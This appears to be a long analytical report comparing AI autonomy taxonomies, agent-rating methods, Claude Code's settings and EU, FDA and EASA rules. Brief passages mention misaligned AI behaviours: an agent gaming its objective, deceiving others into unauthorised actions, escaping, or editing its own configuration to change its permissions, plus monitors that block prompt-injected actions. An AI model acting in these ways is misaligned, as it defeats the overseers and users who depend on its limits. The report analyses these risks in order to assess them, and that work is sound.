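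Even one of these scales can contain hidden weights. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel calculate efficacy from a grid that combines the agent's degree of control with its type of environment. An agent that can only observe scores 0. For other agents, the score equals 1 to 3 points for control plus 0 points for a simulated environment, 1 point for an environment the agent can affect only through people, or 2 points for a physical environment.

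An agent with complete control of a simulation therefore scores 3, the same as a robot with a minor effect on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the weightings may need adjusting for particular uses.

None of the four scales measures adaptivity or output indeterminacy. *Defining AI Agents* uses five dimensions, including autonomy and, separately, learning and adaptation. On this scheme, an agent could learn a great deal and still depend heavily on outside guidance.

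### INSYTE's eight scales

Porter and colleagues' INSYTE rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight scales. Two describe the system's design, two its functions, two its operating environment and two its independence from people. There are 6⁸ = 1,679,616 possible combinations of scores. INSYTE displays a system's scores on a radar chart with one axis for each scale.

The first scale, underspecification, measures how far a system can achieve its objectives without explicit instructions on how to do so.

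| Level | Where the system's requirements come from |
|---|---|
| 0 | Entirely from rules or instructions that people wrote |
| 1 | Mostly from written rules, typically over two thirds, with the rest learned |
| 2 | Partly from written rules, typically under one third, with the rest learned |
| 3 | Mostly from labelled data, or from trial and error in a fully specified environment or with frequent human feedback |
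| 4 | From mostly unlabelled data, or from trial and error in a partially specified environment or with infrequent human feedback |
| 5 | Mostly from high-level objectives, perhaps with some learning but without human feedback |

Porter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of freedom from human input. A system that runs without an operator is free from it during operation, while an underspecified system was free from some of it during development, because engineers left the system to work out part of its own method.

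This scale comes closer to measuring technical autonomy than the three criteria do, because it can separate the frozen coding agent from the calculator. The calculator scores 0, since people wrote all of its rules. The agent would score much higher, because its model learned from data how to write and repair programs. Its score isn't lowered because the model has stopped learning or because its output is repeatable.

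A weakness of the scale is that the score depends on how developers made a system as well as on what it does. If engineers studied a small trained network and wrote rules that reproduced its behaviour exactly, the network might score 3 and the rules 0. The level descriptions also leave a gap between levels 1 and 2, because a system with half of its requirements in written rules has too few for level 1 and too many for level 2, although the word "typically" gives an assessor some discretion.

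The scale is hard to apply, even to Porter and colleagues' own examples. One version of CLARA, their telephone assistant for patients, is a single language model with minimal rules that learned most of its conversation from unlabelled data. They rate it level 2, although the description seems closer to level 4. They rate the version that combines language models with explicit rules level 3, so the version with more written rules counts as less specified.

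### Three parts of a self-driving system

In another worked example, Porter and colleagues score three components of an automated driving system. The first brakes in emergencies, the second overtakes on motorways and the third drives through intersections.

| Scale | What it measures | Braking | Overtaking | Intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Working without explicit instructions | 1 | 3 | 3 |
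| Adaptiveness | Coping with uncertainty and change | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Breadth | Range of tasks or outputs | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Depth | Complexity of each task | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Environmental diversity | Variety of things in the environment and their interactions | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Environmental dynamism | Speed, size and frequency of changes in the environment | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Independence from intervention | Working without human help | 3 | 2 | 1 |
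| Independence from oversight | Working without human monitoring | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The braking component scores lowest on the first six scales and highest on the last two. It uses machine learning to detect vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but its decision to brake follows mostly fixed rules. It acts only in emergencies, so it seldom needs help. The intersection component has to predict what many road users will do and negotiate with them. It needs frequent help and constant monitoring.

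A role-based ladder would rank the braking component highest, because it leaves people the least to do, while a ladder based on task complexity would rank the intersection component highest. The profile shows both facts, and it also shows a likely safety problem, since the component that needs the most supervision is also the hardest to supervise.

The last score also depends on the component's history. The intersection component gets 0 for independence from oversight partly because it is still early in development. If it performed well in testing, its developers might relax the monitoring, and its score would rise without any change to the software.

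The eight scales still leave out output indeterminacy. A crash investigator could not tell from the overtaking component's profile whether it would repeat a manoeuvre given the same sensor data.

### Sixteen people try the framework

Porter and colleagues tested INSYTE in two rounds, with seven participants in the first and nine in the second. The participants included researchers, doctors and engineers, and half of the group had at least ten years' experience. Each used an online worksheet to score a system, such as a robotaxi or a medical robot, and then filled in a questionnaire.

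In the first round, 57% of participants rated the process "easy", "quite easy" or "some effort", rather than "quite difficult" or "difficult". Porter and colleagues then clarified the level descriptions and added examples, and the figure rose to 100% in the second round. The groups were small, with three people reporting difficulty in the first round and nobody in the second. Since different people took part in each round, some of the improvement may be due to chance.

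In the second round, all participants found five of the scales acceptably easy to apply, and 89% (eight in nine) found the same for each of adaptiveness, breadth and depth. One participant noted that a system's adaptiveness shows only after it has met uncertainty in operation. Another was unsure whether the user of a medical decision-support tool counted as part of the system. A similar problem of deciding where a system's boundary lies affects the information measures of autonomy.

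Of the 16 participants, 15 thought INSYTE could be useful in their work, above all for communication between people with different expertise. The other participant, who worked at an AI software company, thought it would suit regulators better. Participants had mixed opinions on its value for deciding legal liability, and none had a legal background.

The evaluation is reasonable evidence that specialists can use the framework and like it, but it did not measure whether two people would give the same system the same scores. Such agreement matters more for a classification than how easy it feels to use, particularly as some participants struggled to choose between levels 2 and 3.

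### Bringing the weights back

Profiles often fail to rank systems. No two of the three driving components can be ranked from their profiles alone, because each scores higher than each of the others on at least one scale. Some families of systems can be ranked, such as Porter and colleagues' four versions of a solar farm inspection robot, where each version scores at least as high as the one before on all eight scales.

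Adding scales makes it less likely that two systems can be ranked, because one must score at least as high as the other on every scale. On one scale with six levels, the first score is at least as high as the second in 21 of the 36 possible pairs. For two patterns of scores picked at random, the chance that this holds on all eight scales is (21/36)⁸, or about 1.3%. Allowing for either order doubles this to about 2.7%, so roughly 97% of pairs cannot be ranked, compared with 46% for Simmler and Frischknecht's four yes/no properties. Real systems' scores tend to rise and fall together, so the true share is probably lower than 97%.

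Porter and colleagues avoid giving any scale priority, but they suggest that regulators and insurers could use the patterns to calculate an overall risk score. Any such calculation needs weights. Adding up the eight scores, which gives 15 for braking, 25 for overtaking and 29 for intersections, weights every scale equally, and six of the eight do not measure independence from people.

Suppose the two independence scores count *w* times as much as the others. The totals are then:

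Braking: 10 + 5*w*

Overtaking: 22 + 3*w*

Intersections: 28 + *w*

The intersection component ranks first if *w* is below 3, overtaking if *w* is between 3 and 6, and braking if *w* is above 6. Each component can therefore rank first, and the profiles don't show which weight is right.

Participants liked INSYTE's radar chart because it shows a system at a glance. However, the area of the shape depends on the order of the axes, so the chart can introduce weights that no one chose. If the intersection component's three low scores were spread among its high ones instead of sitting next to each other, its shape would be a quarter smaller, and a viewer who judged by size would get a different impression from the same scores.

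Weighted totals can also miss risky combinations. One participant gave the example of a rigidly specified system in a very dynamic environment. Such a system scores low on underspecification and high on environmental dynamism. Making it less rigid might make it safer but would raise its total, so a regulator would need a separate rule for this combination.

Another possibility is to set a threshold on each scale. Porter and colleagues suggest that an updated system could need recertification once it reaches certain scores. But a rule for any system that scores 4 on either adaptiveness or breadth treats those two scores as equally serious, which is also a kind of weighting.

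Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use each scale to inform a different safeguard, which postpones the need to weigh the scales against each other. A regulator could set monitoring requirements by autonomy and safety tests by efficacy without comparing the two scores. But if one system had more autonomy and another had more efficacy, an inspector with time to examine only one of them would still have to decide which matters more.

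## Assigning levels to present AI agents

To score an AI agent, whether on one scale or eight, an inspector needs evidence, which can come from the agent's code, its visible actions, records of how people use it, or its maker's documents.

The inspector also has to know what counts as an agent, but *Defining AI Agents* finds no widely accepted definition. OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", emphasises the result and is closer to automation. Anthropic's, language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", emphasises the method and is closer to technical autonomy. A script that runs the same ten steps every night might meet the first definition but not the second.

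The names of levels are not settled either. On a scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), "consultant" is level 2 and describes the AI, which helps only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, "consultant" is level 3 and describes the user, who gives advice while the agent does most of the work, so a supplier who advertised a "consultant-level agent" could mean either.

According to the compendium, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs tasks. These benchmarks miss changes in the user's role, because an agent's score would probably stay about the same if its developers made it ask permission before every command.

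### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues proposed assessing an agent's autonomy by reading its code instead of running it, which costs less and keeps the agent from doing damage during the test. They studied ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and examined each one's orchestration code, which passes text between a language model and its tools. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes.

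| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications scored lower / middle / higher | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed interactions between agents | No set end to the interactions | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
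| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |

The agreement figures are kappa values, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The value across all five attributes was 0.64.

Some scores depend mainly on one line of code, AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". An inspector can find this setting quickly, but it may not show how much a person actually controls. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one subagent needed a human and the subagents that carried out the work did not. Dream Team still got a higher autonomy score for human involvement than GraphRAG, possibly because the human was only a fallback in Dream Team but the main source of input in GraphRAG.

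Cihon and colleagues also found that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, so the people who wrote AutoGen partly set the autonomy of applications they might never have seen. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default of running code inside a protected container.

The five attributes measure an agent's possible impact and people's oversight of it, but not whether the agent learns or whether its output varies. In their review of earlier scales, Cihon and colleagues list Simmler and Frischknecht's taxonomy as a scale of human oversight, using its automation levels and leaving out the autonomy axis. Code inspection could cover some of the missing properties, since an update rule or a random sampling step is visible in code. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but think it misses how the user and the agent interact.

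### Watching what the machine does

Pittman's method compares a machine's actions with human ones without needing access to the code. It treats each sequence of actions as a string of symbols. The score is the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into the other. A score below 2 gives level 1, 2 to 2.9 gives level 2, and so on up to level 5.

Suppose a human driver at a junction slows down, signals, turns and accelerates. A self-driving car that does the same things in the same order has a distance of 0, so it gets level 1. A car that does them in reverse order has a distance of 3 or 4, depending on the version of the measure, and gets level 3 or 4. The method would therefore rank a dangerous car above one that drives like a competent person.

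Pittman says the result is only a minimum level, because an observer cannot infer the most a machine could do. The caution is sensible, but it does not fix the ranking of the two cars. Pittman did not test the method on real machines.

### Records of real use

Companies that run agents can observe far more of what they do than outsiders can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single use of a tool such as a search engine. The paper also used data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, including a sample of 500,000 sessions.

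The median turn in Claude Code, measured from a user message to the agent's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model would finish the same work sooner and so appear less autonomous.

New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and interrupting when needed. A rating based only on approvals would miss the increase in interruptions.

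Anthropic had Claude score the tool calls for autonomy from 1 to 10, where a low score means following explicit instructions and a high score means operating independently. Anthropic then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions, such as trading cryptocurrency (7.7) and retrieving patients' medical records (3.2). It did not define the ten levels and treats the scores only as a way to compare actions. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop. This is probably an overestimate, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

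Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring technical autonomy, because it looks at who decides how the work gets done. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a classifier listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These figures depend on what the classifier counts as a meaningful decision and how it separates planning from execution. They are still better evidence than turn length, because they would not change if Claude worked faster.

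Records of use are also more reliable than people's own reports of how much they delegate. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals do a data-science task with an AI agent. The professionals' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work.

### Rating one coding agent

Claude Code is a useful test case because its documents contain most of the information needed to place it on the ladders. The details below are from November 2026.

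The weights appear to be frozen during use. According to Anthropic, each session begins with a fresh context, and two mechanisms carry knowledge between sessions: instruction files that users write and notes that Claude writes. Both are text and do not change the model.

Those notes make the agent's memory persistent. Claude bases them on the user's corrections and preferences, and Anthropic says each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. If a user tells the agent on Monday to run a certain test before saving changes, it may run it unprompted on Tuesday.

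Claude Code's inputs are open because it can read files, run commands, reach the network and exchange messages with other agents. Nobody can list all of those inputs in advance.

The agent can edit some of its own instructions. It writes its notes unasked and, on command, drafts an instruction file or suggests improvements to an existing one. It can also write a script and run it as a tool. Its permissions are better protected because the surrounding program enforces them instead of the model. Anthropic also keeps a list of protected file locations, and the program never automatically approves changes to them unless the user has made available a mode that bypasses permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes coding agents for scientific work, justifies such limits on the grounds that an agent that could freely edit its own configuration might change its own permissions.

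Language-model products usually draw their tokens at random, and the ratings here assume that Claude Code does too. An assessor could check this more easily by running the same task several times than by reading documents. *Defining AI Agents* describes separate measures for whether the runs succeed equally often, take the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money.

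For success, an assessor can mark each run 1 or 0, calculate the sample variance *s*², and use:

C = 1 − *s*² / 0.25

Ten successes in ten runs give a score of 1, and nine give 0.6. Ten failures also give 1, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. An agent could also fix the same bug by a different route each time, making it consistent in outcome but not in method. Simmler and Frischknecht ask about repeatable output but don't specify which kind of consistency matters.

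The last fact needed is how often the agent asks its user for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview that developers had to enable. Anthropic says that in the latest versions, new interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in this mode by default. A second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks any that go beyond the request or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read.

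With these settings, the four ladders give the following ratings:

- Simmler and Frischknecht: level 5. The agent is opaque, its output varies, it learns through its notes, and it can widen its inputs. This assumes that keeping notes counts as learning. If only a change to the weights counts, the agent has no level, because it is open without being adaptive.
- Gipiškis and colleagues: level 6, the "autopoietic" level, if the requirement of transparency at levels 3 to 6 is a mistake. The agent cooperates with other agents and modifies its own notes without help. Someone who did not regard the notes as part of the agent would choose level 5.
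- Gaggioli and colleagues: level 4. Output varies and the agent adjusts to its user, but it doesn't continuously update its model, as level 5 requires.
- Feng and colleagues: level 4. The agent plans and carries out the work, and users can specify in advance which actions need their approval. The classifier's reviews don't lower the level, because this ladder considers only the involvement of the user who made the request.

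The last rating is a compromise. Claude Code rarely asks its users anything, but they can interrupt it and edit its files at any time, as a level 2 collaborator can.

The level 6 rating is also odd, because a coding assistant reaches it by writing down that its user prefers short comments. Gipiškis and colleagues meant that level to flag systems that might escape a test environment and copy themselves.

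### Changing one setting at a time

The table shows how the ratings change when one setting changes and the rest stay the same. In it, notes count as learning, the transparency requirement is corrected, and the user's request is the input. The last two rows are for the language model alone, without tools, notes or files.

| Configuration | Simmler and Frischknecht | Gipiškis and colleagues | Gaggioli and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
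|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Sampling off | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Memory off | None | None | 4 | 4 |
| Approval required | 5 | 6 or 5 | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Model alone, sampling on | 3 | 3 | None | None |
| Model alone, sampling off | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |

Turning sampling off changes none of the agent's ratings, because the same request can still lead to different work on another day: the notes, the project's files and the web pages may have changed. An assessor who counted all of that text as input would call the output determinate, as long as the server's arithmetic was repeatable. The agent would then have no level on the first two ladders and drop to level 3 on the one by Gaggioli and colleagues.

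For the model alone, by contrast, the same change alters the rating on all three property-based ladders.

With memory turned off, the agent has no level on two of the ladders, because neither has a level for a system that is open but does not learn. It stays at level 4 on the ladder by Gaggioli and colleagues, because adjusting to feedback within a conversation is enough for that level. Even without its notes, the agent could record a lesson in a comment in the project's code and read it the next day, so the row assumes that every session starts from a fresh copy of the project.

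Requiring approval changes an agent's rating most on Feng and colleagues' ladder. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. This fits level 1, except that the agent still drafts the plan, which is more typical of level 2. The property-based ratings hardly change, because approval doesn't affect whether a system learns or varies its output. The one possible exception is level 6, which requires self-modification without human help. If the user had to approve each note, the agent would drop to level 5.

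The change to manual mode also assumes that people read what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests checking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. Testers can also insert harmless but wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice them, and testers can block the actions before they take effect.

A model's rating is therefore a poor guide to the rating of a product built on it. The same model can be at level 2, 3 or 5 on Simmler and Frischknecht's scale, depending on software that the model's developers may not have written. Anthropic similarly writes that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" but emerges from the model, the user and the product together.

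A single level for a whole product can also be too coarse. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied Feng and colleagues' levels to 30 widely used agents, mainly from public documents, and found that most covered a range of levels. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4. HubSpot's Breeze was at levels 1 to 3 while a business designed an agent with it, but at level 5 once the agent ran on automatic triggers.

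*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) rates each event by the authority an agent exercised at the time, rather than the most its maker advertises. In one case, a coding agent from Replit issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a task that a user had delegated. The registry codes this as semi-autonomous. This approach is good for investigating an accident, but a buyer cannot use it to learn what to expect beforehand.

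A rating can also go out of date without anyone changing the agent's settings. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding agent that uses a developer's decisions to learn when to check in, so it asks less about familiar work and more about unfamiliar work. To handle such changes, *Soei* (2026) proposes that an agent earn a level for one class of task by meeting set targets in tests, and lose it automatically if later results fall short, for instance after a model upgrade.

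### Whether raters agree

There is little evidence that two people would independently give the same agent the same level. The most direct test, a pilot by Cihon and colleagues, covered ten applications with three raters and used different attributes from the property-based ladders.

The lowest figure in that pilot, 0.30 for actions, may understate how well the raters agreed. When most systems belong in one category, as eight of the ten did here, raters often agree by chance, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. *AgentStripes* (2026) reports an extreme case. Three judges rated agents' code on many items. On one item, 75 of the 76 ratings were identical, yet the agreement statistic was 0.00. On another, whether the code specified the inputs to the agent's tools, it was 0.95. The researchers planned another check but could not find independent raters for it.

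Staufer and colleagues had a second person review all 1,350 entries in their index, and only 37 had discrepancies. But a reviewer who sees the first answer is not an independent rater, and most of the entries did not concern autonomy levels.

Other studies measured agreement on related questions. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), experts rated the feasible level of human agency in work tasks. Their agreement was 0.51, even though the researchers had added reviews to keep each task's ratings close together. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), two researchers sorted developers' written answers about how much AI autonomy they would accept, and their agreement was 0.94. Sorting stated preferences is probably easier than working out what a system does.

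None of these studies had independent raters place the same agents on a property-based ladder. Two careful raters could read the same documents about Claude Code, and one could record level 5 on Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder while the other recorded no level, because only one of them counted the agent's notes as learning.

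## How standards, law and risk management use the criteria

If a legal duty depends on whether an agent's notes count as learning, a court has to choose one answer, whereas two raters who disagree can record both. The most influential legal definitions of AI avoid part of this problem because they name autonomy and adaptiveness separately and do not rank systems by either.

OECD member countries approved their current definition of an AI system in November 2023. Under this definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition allows for differences in autonomy and in adaptiveness after deployment, but it sets no minimum for either.

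The EU's AI Act has nearly the same wording, but Article 3(1) requires an AI system to be designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and because of the word "may", a model that doesn't learn in use can still qualify.

### A low bar for autonomy

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (29 July 2025) define autonomy as some independence from human involvement. This excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs typed input but produces the output by itself is autonomous enough, as is an expert system that only makes recommendations.

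The Commission's test describes something much closer to automation than to technical autonomy. It is far less demanding than the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, which requires a system to be able to change its own goal or domain of use. Read literally, the test would include even a pocket calculator, because a user who types 2 + 3 does not specify the answer.

The Commission interprets adaptiveness as learning during use. It adds that the changed system may give different results for the same inputs, which fits the narrow reading of "input" that excludes the system's history. The Commission describes autonomy and adaptiveness as separate dimensions, whereas on Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder adaptiveness is one of the steps towards autonomy. The EU definition does not include random variation in the output.

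### Which simple systems are not AI

Almost every system passes the autonomy test, so the inference condition has to exclude ordinary software. The Commission uses "inference" broadly to include learning from data during development, so a frozen model meets the condition. Databases that filter customers by purchase date, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards do not meet it, because they follow fixed instructions or only describe data.

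The EU definition gives these results for the five systems compared earlier:

| System | Level on Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder | AI system under the EU definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 1 | No |
| Slot machine | 3 | No |
| Self-tuning autopilot | 4 | Unclear |
| Chess program | 2 | Probably not |
| Frozen agent | 2 | Yes |

The definition distinguishes the frozen agent from the calculator, which none of the three technical criteria could do. But it does so based on how developers built the agent, not on autonomy or adaptiveness.

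The autopilot is hard to classify. The Commission says some self-adjusting systems, such as software that allocates a satellite's bandwidth, may fall outside the definition if their adjustments only improve computational performance. The autopilot's adjustments change how it steers, so this exception does not clearly apply. But the Commission also treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and engineers have used self-tuning controllers since the 1970s.

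The Commission's guidelines give a chess program that searches ahead with the standard minimax method as an example of software that is not AI, yet they list search methods among the techniques that make something AI. They also count early medical expert systems as AI, although human experts supplied the knowledge in them, but later refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". A supplier of a rule-based diagnostic program could therefore cite the guidelines to argue either that the program is AI or that it isn't.

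Simple predictors are excluded too, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. A system is not AI if a basic statistical rule could perform as well, even if the system technically uses machine learning. Taken literally, this test would exempt a neural network from the law if it performed no better than such a rule.

The Commission excludes some systems that can infer, partly because of their limited capacity to "adjust autonomously their output". This seems to count adaptiveness, an optional criterion, against some systems and not others, since a frozen neural network may have no more capacity to adjust itself after release than the excluded systems do.

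The Act imposes no duties for most systems that meet the definition. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which are classified mainly by their use. These include AI for recruitment, education and law enforcement, and some safety components of regulated products. A system's level of autonomy doesn't make it high-risk, though the Commission considers that level important when providers design human oversight.

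### What the 2026 amendments changed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI but did not change the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). In the text dated 8 July 2026 from the Council of the EU (2026), the only changes to the Act's list of definitions are a revised definition of "safety component" and two new entries about company size. Article 3(1) also appears unchanged in the marked-up version of the whole Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

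The amendments postponed the high-risk requirements, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Adaptiveness matters more after a high-risk system is on the market. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The provider must repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

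A system can learn in operation without this counting as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the provider can determine the changes in advance, include them in the initial assessment and record them in the technical documentation. The system may then learn within those limits without a new assessment. CERRE is a Brussels think tank. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that contributed support or input to the series, and they have an interest in how often providers must repeat assessments.

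A system that never learns can still need a new assessment. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and its personnel department changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off using settings the vendor provided. These changes may alter the system's risks even though nobody has changed its code or training data. CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification, since the answer depends partly on how much the first assessment covered.

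In another example, a system becomes less safe even though it has not changed. A hospital uses one program to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them on the ward afterwards. The monitor sets stricter alarm limits for patients rated high-risk. The risk program's maker then recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan that assessors have already accepted, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the monitor was validated with the old scores. If a patient who would once have been rated high-risk now falls into a lower class, the monitor will apply looser limits and may sound the alarm too late.

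Each program could pass its own test for substantial modification while the combination got worse. An autonomy ladder would not reveal the problem either, because the update would leave the ward monitor's properties and level unchanged.

The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For instance, a recruitment system that learned from the careers of people it had recommended would have no data on how the people it rejected might have done.

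### Planned changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer does not need to apply again for each change it covers. The guidance dates from 18 August 2025 and replaced a version from December 2024. Like the Commission's guidelines, it is not legally enforceable, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out.

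A plan describes the changes, sets out how they will be developed and tested, and assesses their effects. Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans, and its maker wants to retrain it every three months. The plan might specify which new scans the maker will use and how accurate each version must be before hospitals receive it. Retraining the program to find tumours as well would be outside that plan. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application.

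The plan must state whether changes are automatic or manual, and whether they are global or local, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The software makes automatic changes by itself, while manual changes need some human action or decision. Global changes are the same on every device, while local changes depend on the patients or the clinic.

These distinctions are more informative than classifying a system as adaptive or not. If the stroke program learned locally, two hospitals that bought the same product could have different programs a year later. A test at one hospital would then be weak evidence of how well the program works at the other. With global updates, every hospital would have the same program, but a bad update would reach all of them.

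### Levels and learning in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its AI levels on the human's role. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, and at Level 2 the person and the AI work as a team. Level 3 is "advanced automation", in which the person may be remote or absent.

The second issue of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024, gives guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. It treats learning as a separate subject, learning assurance, which concerns the evidence that training has produced a model fit for its purpose. The guidance covers models that are frozen at approval, not ones that keep learning in service. It therefore applies to a Level 2 system with frozen weights but would not apply to a Level 1 aid that learned from each flight.

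EASA says a proposed third issue would extend the guidance to Level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Developers can complete that training before a model enters service, so including the technique would not in itself allow aircraft systems to learn in flight.

In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

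### Do risks accumulate by level?

None of these regulators assumes that a system's place on a property-based ladder indicates how dangerous it is. Gipiškis and colleagues come closer to that view, arguing that systems at higher levels of autonomy have "a superset of risks" compared with those at lower levels, meaning all the same risks and possibly more.

They give examples of risks at several levels. People can misuse even a system whose only listed property is non-transparency. An adaptable system may also learn to score well on its objective in ways its developers did not want. A cooperative system might deceive or persuade others into taking unauthorised actions, and a system at the top level might also escape.

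In symbols, let S and T be the sets of properties that two systems have, and R(S) and R(T) the kinds of risk that come with them. The claim is then:

If S ⊆ T, then R(S) ⊆ R(T)

A system can also be risky because it lacks one of these properties. A system that cannot adapt may fail when conditions change, and if a system's output is repeatable, every copy will make the same mistake. If one car in a fleet of 10,000 with identical, fixed software misreads a new type of road sign, all of them will misread it until someone updates the software. An attacker can also rehearse against a repeatable system, because a trick that worked once will work again.

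The formula also covers the kinds of risk but not their size, although Gipiškis and colleagues define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A hospital pump that calculates each patient's dose of a powerful drug by a fixed, published formula, with no nurse checking, is at level 1 because it has none of the ladder's properties. A writing assistant that learns its user's style and searches the internet could be at level 5. The assistant has more ways to go wrong, but an error in the pump's formula could kill people before anyone noticed.

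The pump's low autonomy level does have some value, because engineers can test a fixed program more thoroughly than a learning one. That testing helps only if it covers the conditions the pump will meet in use, and it doesn't replace the nurse.

Gipiškis and colleagues could reply that they grade supervision separately, on the ISO/IEC 22989 automation scale, and that they distinguish supervision by people, by weaker AI systems and by rule-based programs. On this view the pump has low autonomy and little supervision, and the claim about accumulating risk concerns only autonomy. That defence is fair, but it means that the autonomy level alone is not enough to decide how much care a system needs.

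This agrees with Porter and colleagues' warning that a low level can make a system seem low-risk. Risk can also come from several systems interacting. Gipiškis and colleagues cite the 2010 Flash Crash, a brief stock-market collapse. Trading programs contributed to it by reacting to one another, although each was working as intended. Rating each program separately would not have revealed that risk.

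The claim is best defended as a rule about checklists. If developers give an existing system the ability to learn but keep its task, setting and supervision the same, they will need new checks, and most of the old ones will still apply. Without such a rule, a team looking for signs of deception might forget to check whether an ordinary user could misuse the product. An unnecessary check usually just wastes some time, while missing a real risk could do far more harm.

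The rule therefore makes sense when a system moves up a level. It does not justify skipping checks on a system at a low level, or assuming that such a system is safer than a different one at a higher level.

### Choosing a taxonomy for the job

A legal threshold has to determine whether each system is covered, and lawyers should be able to predict the answer. It doesn't need to rank the systems on either side. A ladder that leaves some systems without a level would be a poor choice, because a supplier could argue that those systems were outside the law. Claude Code would lose its level on two of the property-based ladders if its user turned off its memory, and few legislators would want a user's settings to decide whether a law applied. The EU definition has no such gaps, but borderline cases still require judgement, and the Commission warns that they cannot be decided automatically.

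Deciding when to re-test a system requires a record of what the assessors tested and a limit on how far the system may move from it. Levels are too coarse for this, because the learning car that leaves the factory at level 5 is still at level 5 after a year of learning to brake too late. CERRE suggests sorting changes by whether they happen in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the arrangements for human oversight. This would cover an agent's new tools as well as its weights, and also changes people make. If an agent writes several tools a day, assessors could hardly examine each one, so they would have to approve limits on what the tools may do.

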